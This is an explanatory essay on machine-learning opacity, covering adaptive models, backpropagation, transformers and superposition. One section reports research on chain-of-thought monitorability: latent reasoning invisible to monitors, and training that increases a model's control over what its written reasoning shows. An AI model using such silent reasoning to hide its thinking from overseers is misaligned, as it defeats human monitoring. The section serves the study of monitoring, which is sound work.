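# Two sources of opacity in machine learning: hidden layers and models that keep changing

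## What it means for a model to be opaque, and two ways it happens

A machine learning system is opaque when people cannot say why it gives the outputs it gives, even if they are allowed to inspect it. This can happen in two separate ways. The first comes from the structure of the model. A deep neural network passes its input through many intermediate steps whose values have no assigned meaning, so a person can look at every one of them and still learn very little. The second arises when a model keeps changing after people start to use it, because an explanation that was correct last week can be wrong about the model running today. A system can have either problem or both.

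### Models, parameters and layers

A model, in this field, is a mathematical function that turns an input into a prediction. Suppose a hospital uses one to flag pneumonia, and suppose (the numbers are invented) that it computes a score from three findings:

score = 1.0 × (temperature − 37) + 0.5 × (98 − oxygen) + 0.5 × (age − 40)/10

Temperature is in degrees Celsius, oxygen is the percentage saturation of the blood, and the program reports pneumonia when the score reaches 5. A 60-year-old with a temperature of 39 and an oxygen reading of 92 scores 2 + 3 + 1 = 6, so the program reports pneumonia.

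The multipliers 1.0, 0.5 and 0.5 are the model's parameters, also called weights. An algorithm can set them during training, so nobody has to choose them by hand. It goes through the records of past patients whom doctors have already diagnosed, and adjusts the parameters until the model's predictions come close to the recorded diagnoses. After training, the program applies the parameters to a new patient and returns a score.

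A model is frozen if its parameters stay fixed during use, and adaptive if new data can still change them, continuously or in separate updates. Regulators tend to say "locked" for frozen. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) glossary for medical software defines a locked model as one that gives the same output each time it receives the same input. It defines an adaptive model as one with a set process for changing its behaviour, so the output for a given input may differ before and after a change.

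The pneumonia formula goes from findings to score in one step, which makes it shallow. A neural network adds steps in between. Its first hidden layer might contain 100 units, each of which computes its own weighted sum of the three findings and passes the result through a simple fixed function. The resulting numbers, called the layer's activations, are the input to the next layer, and so on until an output layer produces the score. A network is "deep" if it has several hidden layers. The training data specify the inputs and the desired outputs, but not what any unit in between should represent. Even a tiny network for pneumonia, with two hidden layers of 100 units each, would have 10,601 parameters instead of three multipliers.

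### Secrecy is a different problem

Jenna Burrell's 2016 paper *How the Machine "Thinks"* distinguishes three situations in which people call a system a "black box". A company or government may keep its system secret on purpose. A person may lack the training to read code. Or the system may be open and the reader competent, but the model's workings still do not reduce to reasons a person can follow. Only this third situation is opacity in the sense defined above.

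A credit dispute in Austria shows the difference between secrecy and opacity. A mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had rated the customer's credit standing as insufficient. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025) summarises the ruling on the customer's right to an explanation. A company that pleads trade secrets must give the material to the supervisory authority or the court, which weighs the interests on both sides. This rule determines who can see the material, but seeing it may not be enough to understand the assessment. The judges held that merely handing over an algorithm is not a sufficiently concise and intelligible explanation.

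Philosophers define opacity more generally. Humphreys (2008), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, calls a process epistemically opaque to a person at time *t* if that person does not know all of its epistemically relevant elements at *t*. It is *essentially* opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible to know them all. What counts as relevant can vary, since a step in a proof that one reader needs may seem too trivial to mention to another. Greif, in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*, stresses that opacity in this sense is relative to whoever is trying to know. For example, the pneumonia formula is opaque to a patient who never sees it but transparent to the engineer who wrote it down.

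Humphreys was writing about computer simulations, but his definition fits both sources of opacity well. An engineer can print all 10,601 parameters of the deep pneumonia model, along with every activation for a given patient, but no human can survey the printout and pick out what mattered. The *t* in the definition matters when a model keeps changing. A person who knows the relevant elements of a fixed process can lose that knowledge only by forgetting, but with an adaptive model the knowledge can go out of date even if the person forgets nothing.

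### Inference, training and update opacity

Asking why a model did something can mean several things. In *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, Hatherley (2025) uses three kinds of opacity, taking the definitions of two, inference opacity and training opacity, from Anders Søgaard. All three definitions concern experts who are free to inspect the model.

Inference opacity means that experts cannot say why the model gives output *y* for input *x*. In the deep version of the pneumonia model, a patient's findings go in, "pneumonia" comes out, and the parameters do not tell the doctor why. (Hatherley puts this down to the sheer number of parameters, which exceeds what short-term memory can hold.)

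Training opacity means that experts cannot say how the training data produced the parameters. For example, they may be unable to say why the multiplier for oxygen is 0.5 rather than 0.3. This can be hard even for a shallow model, because many training algorithms process the records a few at a time, and the order of the records can affect the final parameters.

Update opacity means that experts cannot say why a model's current version gives *y* for an input when an earlier version gave something else for the same input. In Hatherley's example, a doctor enters a patient's details into a diagnostic system and accepts the diagnosis. After an update, the system returns a completely different diagnosis for a second patient who is identical to the first in every relevant respect. In the pneumonia formula, retraining on a new year's records might lower the oxygen multiplier from 0.5 to 0.3. The same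 60-year-old would then score 2 + 1.8 + 1 = 4.8, and the program would no longer report pneumonia. The doctor cannot simply trust the newer answer, since an update that improves a model on average may make it worse for some patients. If two hospitals each update their copy of the system on their own patients, a doctor who works at both may even get different diagnoses for identical patients on the same day.

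Hatherley classes update opacity as a subtype of inference opacity. The shallow example doesn't fit this classification neatly, because if the hospital kept both versions of the formula, anyone could compare them and see that the entire change came from oxygen. By the strict definition, no update opacity would remain. Why retraining changed the multiplier would still be unexplained, but that is a question about training. Hatherley also uses a looser wording, on which update opacity occurs whenever *users* cannot understand how or why an update has changed the system. A doctor who wasn't told about the update has this problem, and so does a hospital that overwrote the old version. Keeping old versions and telling people about changes would largely solve the problem for a shallow model. With a deep model, the doctor would still be unable to interpret the list of numbers in either version.

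An obvious objection is that doctors and clinical guidelines also change, often without explanation. Hatherley grants that unexplained changes do harm anywhere, citing the shifting advice on protective equipment early in the COVID-19 pandemic, which left doctors confused and distrustful. But Hatherley thinks the problem is worse in machine learning, partly because colleagues can ask a human expert what changed. This reply seems weaker than it looks, because people often misreport the causes of their own judgements, and chatbots now answer such questions fluently whether or not the answer matches the computation. Hatherley's other replies are stronger. A minor update can disrupt a model's behaviour far more than a minor lesson disrupts a physician's, and one model may affect millions of decisions at once.

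### Drift in the data, drift in the model

The word "drift" causes confusion because people use it for two kinds of change. Data drift is a change over time in the data a model receives. For example, a hospital may replace its records software, or wealthier people may move into the neighbourhood, so that its patient records no longer resemble the training records. The model may well do worse, even though its formula hasn't changed. Behavioural drift is a change over time in what the model outputs for the same input, as when the oxygen multiplier fell from 0.5 to 0.3.

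The FDA's *Request For Public Comment* (2025), on how to monitor medical AI once it is in use, gives "data drift", "concept drift" and "model drift" as names for the same thing. This may not matter much to someone who watches error rates, since data drift and behavioural drift can both show up as falling performance. But it matters a lot for explanations, because behavioural drift can make an explanation false, while data drift leaves the explanation of a frozen model's output as true as before, even as accuracy declines.

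Developers often update a model because the data have drifted, so the two tend to arrive together. They need not. A frozen model can sit through years of data drift without changing a single answer, and retraining on extra records from an unchanged population can alter answers with no data drift at all. (A chatbot that answers one question in two ways within a minute is usually doing neither. Such systems commonly choose their words with a random draw.)

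### Feature attribution and counterfactual explanation

Feature attribution, one of the two usual ways to explain a single output, answers the question "which features mattered, and by how much?" (Sarpong and Commey, 2026, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*). Here a "feature" is one of the inputs, such as temperature. Researchers who study the inside of networks also use the word for a property of the input that the network represents internally.

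An attribution method returns one number per input. In many methods the numbers add up to the difference between the model's output for this case and its output for some reference case:

φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φ_d = f(x) − f(x′)

Here *f* is the model, *x* the case, *x*′ the reference and φ the attributions, one for each of the *d* inputs. Under the original pneumonia formula, a 40-year-old reference patient with a temperature of 37 and an oxygen reading of 98 scores 0. Compared with this reference, the 60-year-old's attributions are 2 for temperature, 3 for oxygen and 1 for age, so oxygen matters most. If the reference patient's oxygen reading is 94 instead, oxygen's attribution falls to 1 and temperature matters most, even though the model and the 60-year-old patient are unchanged.

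If this can happen with three multipliers, we should expect methods to disagree about real networks. Sarpong and Commey report a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean an identical ordering. They conclude that every attribution method makes assumptions, and that a ranking means little unless those assumptions are stated with it.

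A counterfactual explanation describes what would have had to be different to change the outcome. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed it for people subject to automated decisions. In their example, a lender turns down an applicant with an income of £30,000 who would have received the loan with an income of £45,000. Ideally the explanation gives the smallest change to the input that produces the other result, with everything else held constant. For the pneumonia patient, either an oxygen reading above 94 or a temperature below 38 would have brought the score below 5. Which change is smaller depends on how one weighs degrees against percentage points, and Wachter and colleagues accept that several counterfactuals will often help more than a single "closest" one.

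Counterfactual explanations are attractive in law because they don't need to convey anything about the model's internal logic. In the Austrian case, the Court of Justice of the European Union similarly suggested that it could be appropriate to tell the customer how far different personal data would have led to a different result. But a counterfactual covers only one case and gives little idea of the model as a whole. This limitation gets worse when the set of counterfactuals is large. *GradCFA* (2026) partly responds to it with a method that computes attributions and counterfactuals together.

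Both forms describe one version of a model. Hatherley points out that they can help explain why the system gives its current answer, but not why it used to give a different one.

### Shallow or deep, frozen or adaptive

Depth and change are independent of each other, which gives four combinations.

| | Frozen | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|
| Shallow | A fixed credit scorecard: anyone who has the card can check a score by addition, this year or next | A spam filter relearned daily: today's weights are readable, but yesterday's explanation may no longer hold |
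| Deep | A frozen image classifier: the reasons are hard to find, but a correct explanation stays correct | A recommender updated continuously: the reasons are hard to find, and a correct explanation may soon expire |

A credit scorecard adds a set number of points for years in a job and subtracts a set number for missed payments. The lender may refuse to show the scorecard to anyone, but this is secrecy, which a court order can end.

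The simplest kind of spam filter gives each word a weight and adds up the weights in a message. Suppose that on Monday the word "invoice" has little weight. Overnight the filter trains on a wave of fake invoices, and on Tuesday that one word is enough to send a message to the junk folder. An accountant looking for missing mail can find the reason in Tuesday's weights. An explanation based on Monday's weights was accurate on Monday but is now wrong, simply because the filter has changed, even though it has no hidden layers.

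A frozen image classifier is opaque only because of its hidden layers. Networks that detect tumours in medical scans are the standard example. For a long time, US regulators dealt almost entirely with frozen models. When the FDA published a discussion paper on learning software in 2019, the products it had allowed on the market typically had locked algorithms. A radiologist who submits the same scan to such a model in March and October gets the same answer both times. Researchers can take as long as they like to work out what in the scan produced that answer, and if they succeed, their explanation will hold for as long as the hospital keeps the model.

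Every click a viewer makes in the recommender can become training data in the continuous regime that Hatherley describes, where data collection, monitoring and updating form one ongoing loop. An analyst who spends two weeks working out why the recommender showed one viewer a particular film may end up with a good explanation of a version that is no longer in use.

Real systems do not always fit into one cell. Many developers update a model only occasionally, so each version stays fixed for months before the next one replaces it. And a scorecard with a million lines would be too long for any person to understand, even though it has no hidden layers.

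## How stacked layers compute values that nobody assigned a meaning

The deep pneumonia network computes 200 numbers that no doctor specified between the findings and the score. The arithmetic is simple enough to do by hand, and working through it shows why none of these numbers has an assigned meaning.

### The forward pass

Engineers call one run from input to output a forward pass. Each layer *l* multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds a constant and applies a simple nonlinear function:

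h_l = f(W_l h_(l−1) + b_l)

Here h_(l−1) is the list of activations from the previous layer, and h_0 is the input. W_l is a table of weights with one row for each unit in the layer and one column for each incoming number. b_l holds one constant per unit (its bias), and *f* is the nonlinear function. A common choice for *f*, written *r* here, turns negative values into zero and leaves the rest unchanged.

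Suppose one hidden unit in the pneumonia network has invented weights of 0.2 on temperature, −0.1 on oxygen and 0.01 on age, and a bias of 1. For the 60-year-old with a temperature of 39 and an oxygen reading of 92, the sum is 7.8 − 9.2 + 0.6 + 1 = 0.2, so the unit's activation is 0.2. With an oxygen reading of 95, the sum would be −0.1 and the activation 0. The unit responds when a mixture of fever, low oxygen and age passes a threshold, but that mixture has no name in medicine. Each unit in the second layer then combines 100 such mixtures.

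Without the function *r*, two layers would compute W₂(W₁x + b₁) + b₂, which multiplies out to (W₂W₁)x + (W₂b₁ + b₂), another single weighted sum. A fifty-layer pneumonia network without *r* would reduce to three multipliers and a constant, and a doctor could read it as easily as the original formula. With *r*, the layers no longer merge, because a unit can contribute for one patient and add nothing for the next.

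### What training adjusts, and what it leaves open

In a smaller task, we can follow every number. The network receives two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1, and should output 1 if exactly one of them is 1 and 0 otherwise. No single weighted sum can do this, but a network with a hidden layer can. To give 0 for (0,0), the sum's constant must be 0, and to give 1 for (1,0) and (0,1), both weights must be 1, but then (1,1) gives 2. Minsky and Papert studied limits of this kind in 1969, and their results contributed to a temporary decline in neural-network research (Barez, Wu and colleagues, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026).

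Suppose training has nearly reached a solution. Two hidden units compute h₁ = r(x₁ + x₂) and h₂ = r(x₁ + x₂ − 1), and the output is h₁ − 1.5h₂. On the input (1,1), the hidden values are 2 and 1, so the output is 0.5 instead of 0. Training measures this error with a loss, which here is half the squared difference between the output and the target.

Backpropagation, the standard algorithm for training networks, works backwards from the error to compute a slope for each parameter, meaning how fast the loss would rise if that parameter rose. The slope for an output weight is the error times the hidden value that the weight multiplies, so 0.5 × 2 = 1 for the first and 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 for the second. A hidden unit has no error of its own, so the algorithm multiplies the output's error by the weight connecting the unit to the output. This gives 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 for h₁ and 0.5 × (−1.5) = −0.75 for h₂,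 so the loss would fall if h₁ were lower and h₂ higher on this input.

Every parameter then moves a little way against its slope. With a step size of 0.1, the output weights go from 1 and −1.5 to 0.9 and −1.55. The weights into h₁ fall from 1 to 0.95, those into h₂ rise from 1 to 1.075, and the two biases shift in the same directions. The output for (1,1) is now about −0.23, which overshoots but is closer to 0 than before. In a deeper network the same rule runs back through every layer:

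δ_j = f′(z_j) × Σ_k w_kj δ_k

Here δ_j is the signal for hidden unit *j*, z_j is its weighted sum before *f*, and the sum runs over the units *k* in the next layer, where δ_k is the signal for unit *k* and w_kj is the weight connecting *j* to *k*. For *r*, f′ is 1 if the unit was active and 0 otherwise.

All that reached h₂ in this step was the number −0.75. It pushes the unit's value up on one input, and it carries no information about what a high value should stand for. A unit that detected something quite different would have got the same push if it had the same outgoing weight. Only the output has a target. Barez and colleagues put the general point in one line: "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". (A designer can add targets for hidden units to the loss, but then somebody has to choose the concepts and label the data for them.)

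### Two networks that agree on every training example

If training continues, the network may settle on an output of h₁ − 2h₂. We call this version Network A. Network B also has two hidden units, but they compute h₁ = r(x₁ − x₂) and h₂ = r(x₂ − x₁), and its output is h₁ + h₂.

| Input | Target | A: h₁, h₂ | A: output | B: h₁, h₂ | B: output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
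| (1,0) | 1 | 1, 0 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| (0,1) | 1 | 1, 0 | 1 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| (1,1) | 0 | 2, 1 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| (2,0) | none | 2, 1 | 0 | 2, 0 | 2 |
| (0.5,0.5) | none | 1, 0 | 1 | 0, 0 | 0 |

Networks A and B both give the correct output for all four training inputs, but their hidden units compute different values. In A, the first unit counts how many inputs are on, and the second is active only when both are on. In B, the first unit measures how far x₁ exceeds x₂, and the second measures how far x₂ exceeds x₁. Training error cannot distinguish the two networks because it is zero for both.

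The networks disagree on the input (2,0). A gives 0 because the total is 2, the same as for (1,1), while B gives 2 because the difference is 2. Neither answer is a mistake, since the task never included a 2. The networks also disagree within the range of the training inputs. The four training inputs are the corners of a square, and the networks agree along all four edges but disagree everywhere inside, most of all at the centre.

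This matters for explanations of single decisions. Someone might explain the output 1 for (1,0) by saying that the output would have been 0 had both inputs been 0.5. That explanation is true of B but false of A, and an auditor who had tested only the four training inputs could not tell which network was running.

More testing would settle that question, but even knowing every output would not show how the network computes them. A third network, with hidden units r(x₁ − x₂), r(x₁) and r(x₂), outputs twice the first, minus the second, plus the third. For all inputs that are zero or positive, it gives the same output as B, so no test on such inputs could tell the two apart. Yet two of its units copy the inputs, and no unit in B does this.

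Hidden values can still have meanings. The descriptions of A and B above are accurate, though we had to work them out from the weights afterwards. People can also describe some units in real networks. Barez and colleagues recount that in 2014 Zeiler and Fergus visualised what an image network had learned and found that early layers detected edges while deeper ones responded to more complex patterns. A year later Karpathy and colleagues found single units in text networks that tracked quotation marks, brackets or the length of a line, though nobody had trained the units to do so. But researchers have to discover these meanings one at a time, and many units have no single meaning, because a layer can store more features than it has units.

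### Reordering and rescaling

Even the position of a unit is arbitrary. If an engineer swaps two units in a hidden layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, the network computes the same function. A layer of *n* units therefore has *n*! equivalent orderings, which for 100 units is a 158-digit number. The second hidden layer of the pneumonia network can be reordered independently of the first.

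In networks that use *r*, a unit's activation can also be rescaled without changing the output. Doubling the unit's incoming weights and constant term doubles its activation, and halving its outgoing weight cancels the effect. For example, the second unit of Network A could be r(2x₁ + 2x₂ − 2), with the output h₁ − h₂. Its activation on (1,1) would be 2 instead of 1, and no other activation or output would change. The size of an activation therefore means little unless we know the weights that multiply it afterwards.

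These symmetries are a smaller obstacle than the difference between A and B. If we reorder A's units, one still counts the inputs that are on and the other still detects "both on". The symmetries matter in practice when someone compares two networks, because unit 17 in one may be unrelated to unit 17 in the other.

Chance determines which hidden unit learns which function. If all hidden units started with identical weights, backpropagation would give them identical updates and they would stay identical, so training starts from random weights. Small differences between these weights then grow during training. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) lists the starting values among the things that shape a trained network, along with its architecture, training algorithm, data and scale. Two developers with the same data and design can end up with different hidden layers.

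### Following one input through many layers

In the shallow pneumonia formula, one percentage point less oxygen always adds 0.5 to the score, but in a deep network the effect depends on the patient's other values. In Network A, for example, a small rise in x₁ affects the output along two paths. The path through h₁ adds 1 for every unit of x₁, and the path through h₂ subtracts 2 when h₂ is active. At (0.2, 0.2) only h₁ is active, so a small rise in x₁ raises the output. At (0.8, 0.8) both are active, so the same rise lowers it. Whether x₁ counts for or against the answer therefore depends on the other input.

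The pneumonia network has 100 × 100 = 10,000 paths from the oxygen reading to the score. Each path contributes the product of the three weights along it if both hidden units on it are active. With ten hidden layers of 100 units, there would be 10²⁰ paths. Many contributions are positive and many are negative, so other paths may cancel a large contribution from one path.

For any one patient, the set of active units is fixed, so the network reduces to a weighted sum of the findings, with three multipliers that a computer can calculate instantly. These multipliers are exact, but they hold only while the same units stay active, so a slightly different patient may need a different three.

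How quickly the multipliers can change becomes clear if one stacks Network A on itself. As the total of its inputs goes from 0 to 2, A's output rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0. Theorists call this shape the tent map, and Zhao uses it in proofs that some functions are far cheaper to compute with many layers than with few. Now double A's output and feed it into a second copy as the new total. The output goes up and down twice. Every further copy doubles the number of straight pieces, so ten copies, with only 20 hidden units between them, produce 1,024. At that point a change of 0.002 in the total is enough to take the output from 0 to 1, and the next 0.002 takes it back. This is an extreme case built by hand, and a trained network need not zigzag anything like as much. It does show that knowing every weight, and the exact effect of an input at one point, can tell a person almost nothing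 about a point nearby. (Whether depth itself makes real networks hard to explain, or only their size, is a separate question.)

### The layers of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which stack dozens of more elaborate layers. The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers, often thousands long. Each layer then updates these lists in two stages.

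The first stage, attention, moves information between tokens. For every token *i* the layer computes three new lists from the current one, a query q_i, a key k_i and a value v_i. It compares the query of token *i* with the keys of the tokens up to and including it, and turns the comparisons into shares that add up to 1:

a_ij = exp(q_i · k_j / √d) / Σ_m exp(q_i · k_m / √d)

Here *d* is the length of the queries and keys. Token *i* then receives the average of the values v_j, weighted by the shares a_ij. A layer usually does this many times in parallel with different weights. In the second stage, each token's list goes separately through a small network with a hidden layer, like those described above. The layer adds the results of both stages to the token's list, so later layers work on a running total of what earlier layers contributed.

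After the last layer, the model converts the final token's list into a probability for every possible next token. A program picks one token, appends it to the text, and runs the model again. In the basic training on text, the loss depends only on these probabilities and the token that came next. The queries, keys and values have fixed places in the arithmetic, but their contents are unlabelled, like h₁ and h₂.

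An attention share measures only how much of a word's average comes from another word. If "it" draws 60 per cent of its average from "dog", the share doesn't show what information came from "dog" or whether later layers used that information. The share therefore doesn't establish that the model has identified what "it" refers to. According to Barez and colleagues, researchers have openly disputed since 2019 whether attention is enough to explain what happens inside these models.

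### Reasoning that stays inside the layers

An ordinary transformer has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps it can perform in sequence before producing a token. It can get around this limit by writing the steps down. For example, a model asked for (17 + 8) × 3 can first write that 17 + 8 is 25, then read the 25 back in as part of the text. Researchers call these written steps a chain of thought. The model can also answer 75 immediately. If it computes the 25 at all in that case, the 25 exists only as a pattern of activations. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) calls such unwritten steps latent reasoning.

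Latent reasoning can now solve problems much harder than small sums. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve, with no written working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. For the best earlier model AISI tested, the figure was about 6 minutes. These times estimate how hard the problems are for a person, so they don't measure how many steps the model performs.

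OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Jeffrey Wang and colleagues, looks for the causes. The researchers examined how pretraining, architecture, reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data affect two abilities. One is solving problems without a chain of thought, and the other is controlling what the chain of thought contains when a model does write one. The first ability improved with some changes of architecture and with lower perplexity in the base model, that is, the model as it stands after its initial training on text. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen:

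perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ log p_i)

where p_i is the probability that the model gave to the *i*-th token that actually came next, and *N* is the number of tokens. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one tenth has a perplexity of 10. Reinforcement learning and model-generated data could increase the second ability, control over the written text.

The link with perplexity is to be expected, given how training works. Predicting the next token sometimes requires an intermediate result, and backpropagation strengthens whatever hidden values reduce the error. Silent reasoning can therefore develop without anyone asking for it, and the loss has no term that discourages it. draganover (2026) collects further evidence of a strong correlation in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* and urges all the leading laboratories to publish both measures.

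The timing fits too. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's perplexity figures barely moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and then improved a great deal by GPT-6.2. But these figures cover only a handful of models from one company. Mowshowitz also warns that scores depend on how a model splits text into tokens, and reports a concern that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. OpenAI calls the two abilities it measures imperfect proxies for how well people can monitor a model. A model that can solve a problem silently may still write out its working when it is free to do so.

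Architecture is the more disputed cause. A looped transformer runs its activations through the same layers several times before producing a token, which gives it more steps without more parameters. Shortly before Astra's release, the news site The Information reported that Astra used this design and that some or all of its reasoning would become invisible as a result. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the depth of computation in current frontier models, including Astra, was still within a factor of two of GPT-4's, according to 华尔街见闻's *万字详解GPT-6 Astra，Sebastian Raschka带你读懂循环Transformer与隐藏的思维链*. If so, extra depth alone seems unlikely to explain a jump from 6 minutes to 40, and each pass through the layers must be doing more.

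That article is a Chinese translation of *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning* (Raschka, 2026). Raschka sees no evidence that looping shortened Astra's written reasoning. On this view, a stronger model needs less written reasoning because it makes fewer mistakes and backtracks less. This plausibly explains the shorter text, but it doesn't remove the worry about silent reasoning, since a model that needs less written reasoning is by definition doing more of the work inside its layers.

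*Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) treats the chain of thought as one more intermediate representation, which a model learns because it helps to produce the output. On this view, the text is much like h₁ and h₂, except that it is in English. It was never a labelled record of the computation, and it can leave out what drove the answer, just as a hidden unit can fail to match any concept. The paper's experiments suggest a remedy, since training that encouraged the text to retain information about the model's output made the model's behaviour easier to predict from the text.

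A step can still be open to inspection even if nobody can read it as text. Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026), in *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, compared models that write out their reasoning with models that replace the written steps with a few lists of numbers. Monitors had to detect whether a model had relied on a hint in mathematics and question-answering tasks. Their success depended less on whether the reasoning was written than on the task and how much access they had to the model's internals. Hints are simple to look for, so the results may differ for harder targets. But the result suggests unwritten reasoning is a much bigger problem for a customer who sees only the text than for a developer who can inspect the activations.

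## How one layer stores many features in the same units

A developer who can inspect a model's activations might begin by looking for the inputs that make each unit most active. This works for some units, such as those that track quotation marks, but many others respond strongly to things with nothing obvious in common. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) describes a unit in an image network that responds to two types of animal faces and also to car bodies. Researchers call a unit like this polysemantic, and a unit with a single meaning monosemantic. (Most say "neuron" rather than "unit".) When the animal-and-car unit is active, its value alone doesn't show whether the picture contains an animal face or a car body.

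It is hard to say how common such units are. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) compares the 30% of units in the language model GPT-2 that were most active for each class of text in a dataset. The sets for positive and negative film reviews overlapped by more than 60%, whereas two random sets of that size would share about 30% of their units. But positive and negative reviews differ mainly in their verdict, so a unit that responds to any discussion of films would be in both sets.

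A unit can also look more meaningful than it is. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which Bolukbasi and colleagues examined the inputs that scored highest on random mixtures of units. They found coherent patterns in these inputs about as often as in the top-scoring inputs for single units. Barez and colleagues use a definition of "polysemantic" that guards against this by requiring that changing the unit's activation also changes the model's behaviour for both concepts.

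### Features as directions

If single units are the wrong place to look, a pattern across many units may be a better one. We can treat the activations of a layer with *d* units as a point in *d*-dimensional space. According to the linear representation hypothesis, each feature (here, a property of the input that the network represents) has its own direction in this space, and the activations are approximately a weighted sum of these directions:

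h ≈ f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + f_n w_n

Here w_i is the direction of feature *i*, and f_i is the strength of that feature in the current input, or zero if it is absent. The simplest way to read feature *i* is to take the dot product w_i · h, which multiplies each number in w_i by the matching number in *h* and adds up the results. If all the directions have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, the dot product equals f_i.

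A space of *d* dimensions can contain at most *d* directions at right angles to one another. The superposition hypothesis holds that networks store more features than this, so some of the features' directions must overlap. One feature then slightly affects the measured values of others, which is called interference. Interference can be small, because the number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with *d*. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) compares such a network to a compressed version of a larger network whose units each have a single meaning. In the compressed version, many features contribute to each unit, so most units are polysemantic.

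### Five features in two dimensions

Suppose a layer has two units and stores five features as vectors of length 1, at angles of 0, 72, 144, 216 and 288 degrees. Feature 1 is then (1, 0), feature 2 is (0.31, 0.95) and feature 5 is (0.31, −0.95). If the first unit has an activation of 0.31, the cause could be feature 2, feature 5 or a weak feature 1, and we can't tell which from that unit alone.

The dot products do better. Each active feature at full strength adds the cosine of the angle between its direction and the one we are reading:

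| Active features | Reading 1 | Reading 2 | Reading 3 | Reading 4 | Reading 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.31 | 1.31 | −0.50 | −1.62 | −0.50 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.19 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| All five | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With only feature 1 active, each neighbour has a false reading of 0.31. A network can remove these false readings by subtracting 0.31 from every reading and then applying *r*, the function that turns negative values into zero. This leaves 0.69 for feature 1 and zero for the rest, and the next layer can scale 0.69 back up to 1. However, the subtraction also removes any feature with a strength below 0.31.

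When features 1 and 2 are both present, the method still works because they are neighbours and reinforce each other. When features 1 and 3 are both present, they largely cancel because they are 144 degrees apart. Each then has a reading of only 0.19, while feature 2 has a reading of 0.62. Only feature 2 remains after the subtraction, so the method misses the two features that are present and reports one that is absent.

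Whether a feature can be recovered depends on which combinations of features can occur, as well as on how one reads the layer. Features 1 and 3 together produce activations of (0.19, 0.59), the same as feature 2 alone at a strength of 0.62. If features can have any strength, no method can tell these two cases apart. If every feature is either fully on or off, a lookup table could distinguish all 32 combinations, except that it could not tell "none" from "all five".

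This is why superposition needs sparsity, meaning each feature is absent from most inputs. If each of the five features is independently present half the time, 81% of inputs contain two or more of them. That share falls to 8% if each feature is present 10% of the time, and to about 0.1% if each is present 1% of the time.

### The toy models of 2022

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, tested whether training would find such arrangements without any help. They used artificial data, so they knew the true features. Each feature was zero with a chosen probability and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. A small network had to squeeze the features *x* into fewer numbers and then rebuild them:

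h = Wx, x′ = r(Wᵀh + b)

The columns of *W* are the feature directions, Wᵀh contains the dot products, and *b* holds a constant for each feature, like the −0.31 above. The loss was the squared error, with a larger weight on more important features.

With five features and two dimensions, the number of features the network stored depended on sparsity. When all features were always present, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four of them as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five in the pentagon described above. A version without *r* never stored more features than it had dimensions.

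Shi and colleagues work through the smallest possible case, which shows why *r* matters. Two on-or-off features, each present with probability *p*, share a single number, h = f₁ − f₂. The network reads them as r(h) and r(−h). This is correct unless both are present, when they cancel and the network misses both, so the expected squared error is 2p². Storing only the first feature and treating the second as always absent gives an error of *p*, so sharing is better whenever *p* is below one half. At *p* = 0.1, the error is 0.02 with sharing and 0.1 without it. Without *r*, even the best weighted reading accounts for only half the variance of each feature, however rare the features are.

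Sharing doesn't create extra room, though. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) defines the capacity of a feature as the fraction of a dimension that it takes up. For directions of length 1, this is

C_i = 1 / Σ_j (w_i · w_j)²

A feature that overlaps with no other has a capacity of 1, and the capacities cannot add up to more than the number of dimensions. In the pentagon, each of the five features has a capacity of 1/(1 + 2 × 0.31² + 2 × 0.81²) = 0.4, so the total is 2, the limit for two dimensions.

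A layer can also contain both clean and mixed units. In another experiment, Elhage and colleagues applied *r* to the hidden layer as well and gave the network ten features and five units. When features were present more than about half the time, every unit was monosemantic. When they were present 20 to 50% of the time, the three most important features each had their own unit, and three more shared the other two. At 5 to 8%, all five units were polysemantic and together stored eight features. These results come from the best of 1,000 networks trained for each setting, although typical networks were often similar. So finding some clean units in a real layer is not evidence against superposition in that layer. *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024) describes a similar mixture in language models, where Gurnee and colleagues found many features in superposition in early layers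 and dedicated units for some high-level features in middle layers.

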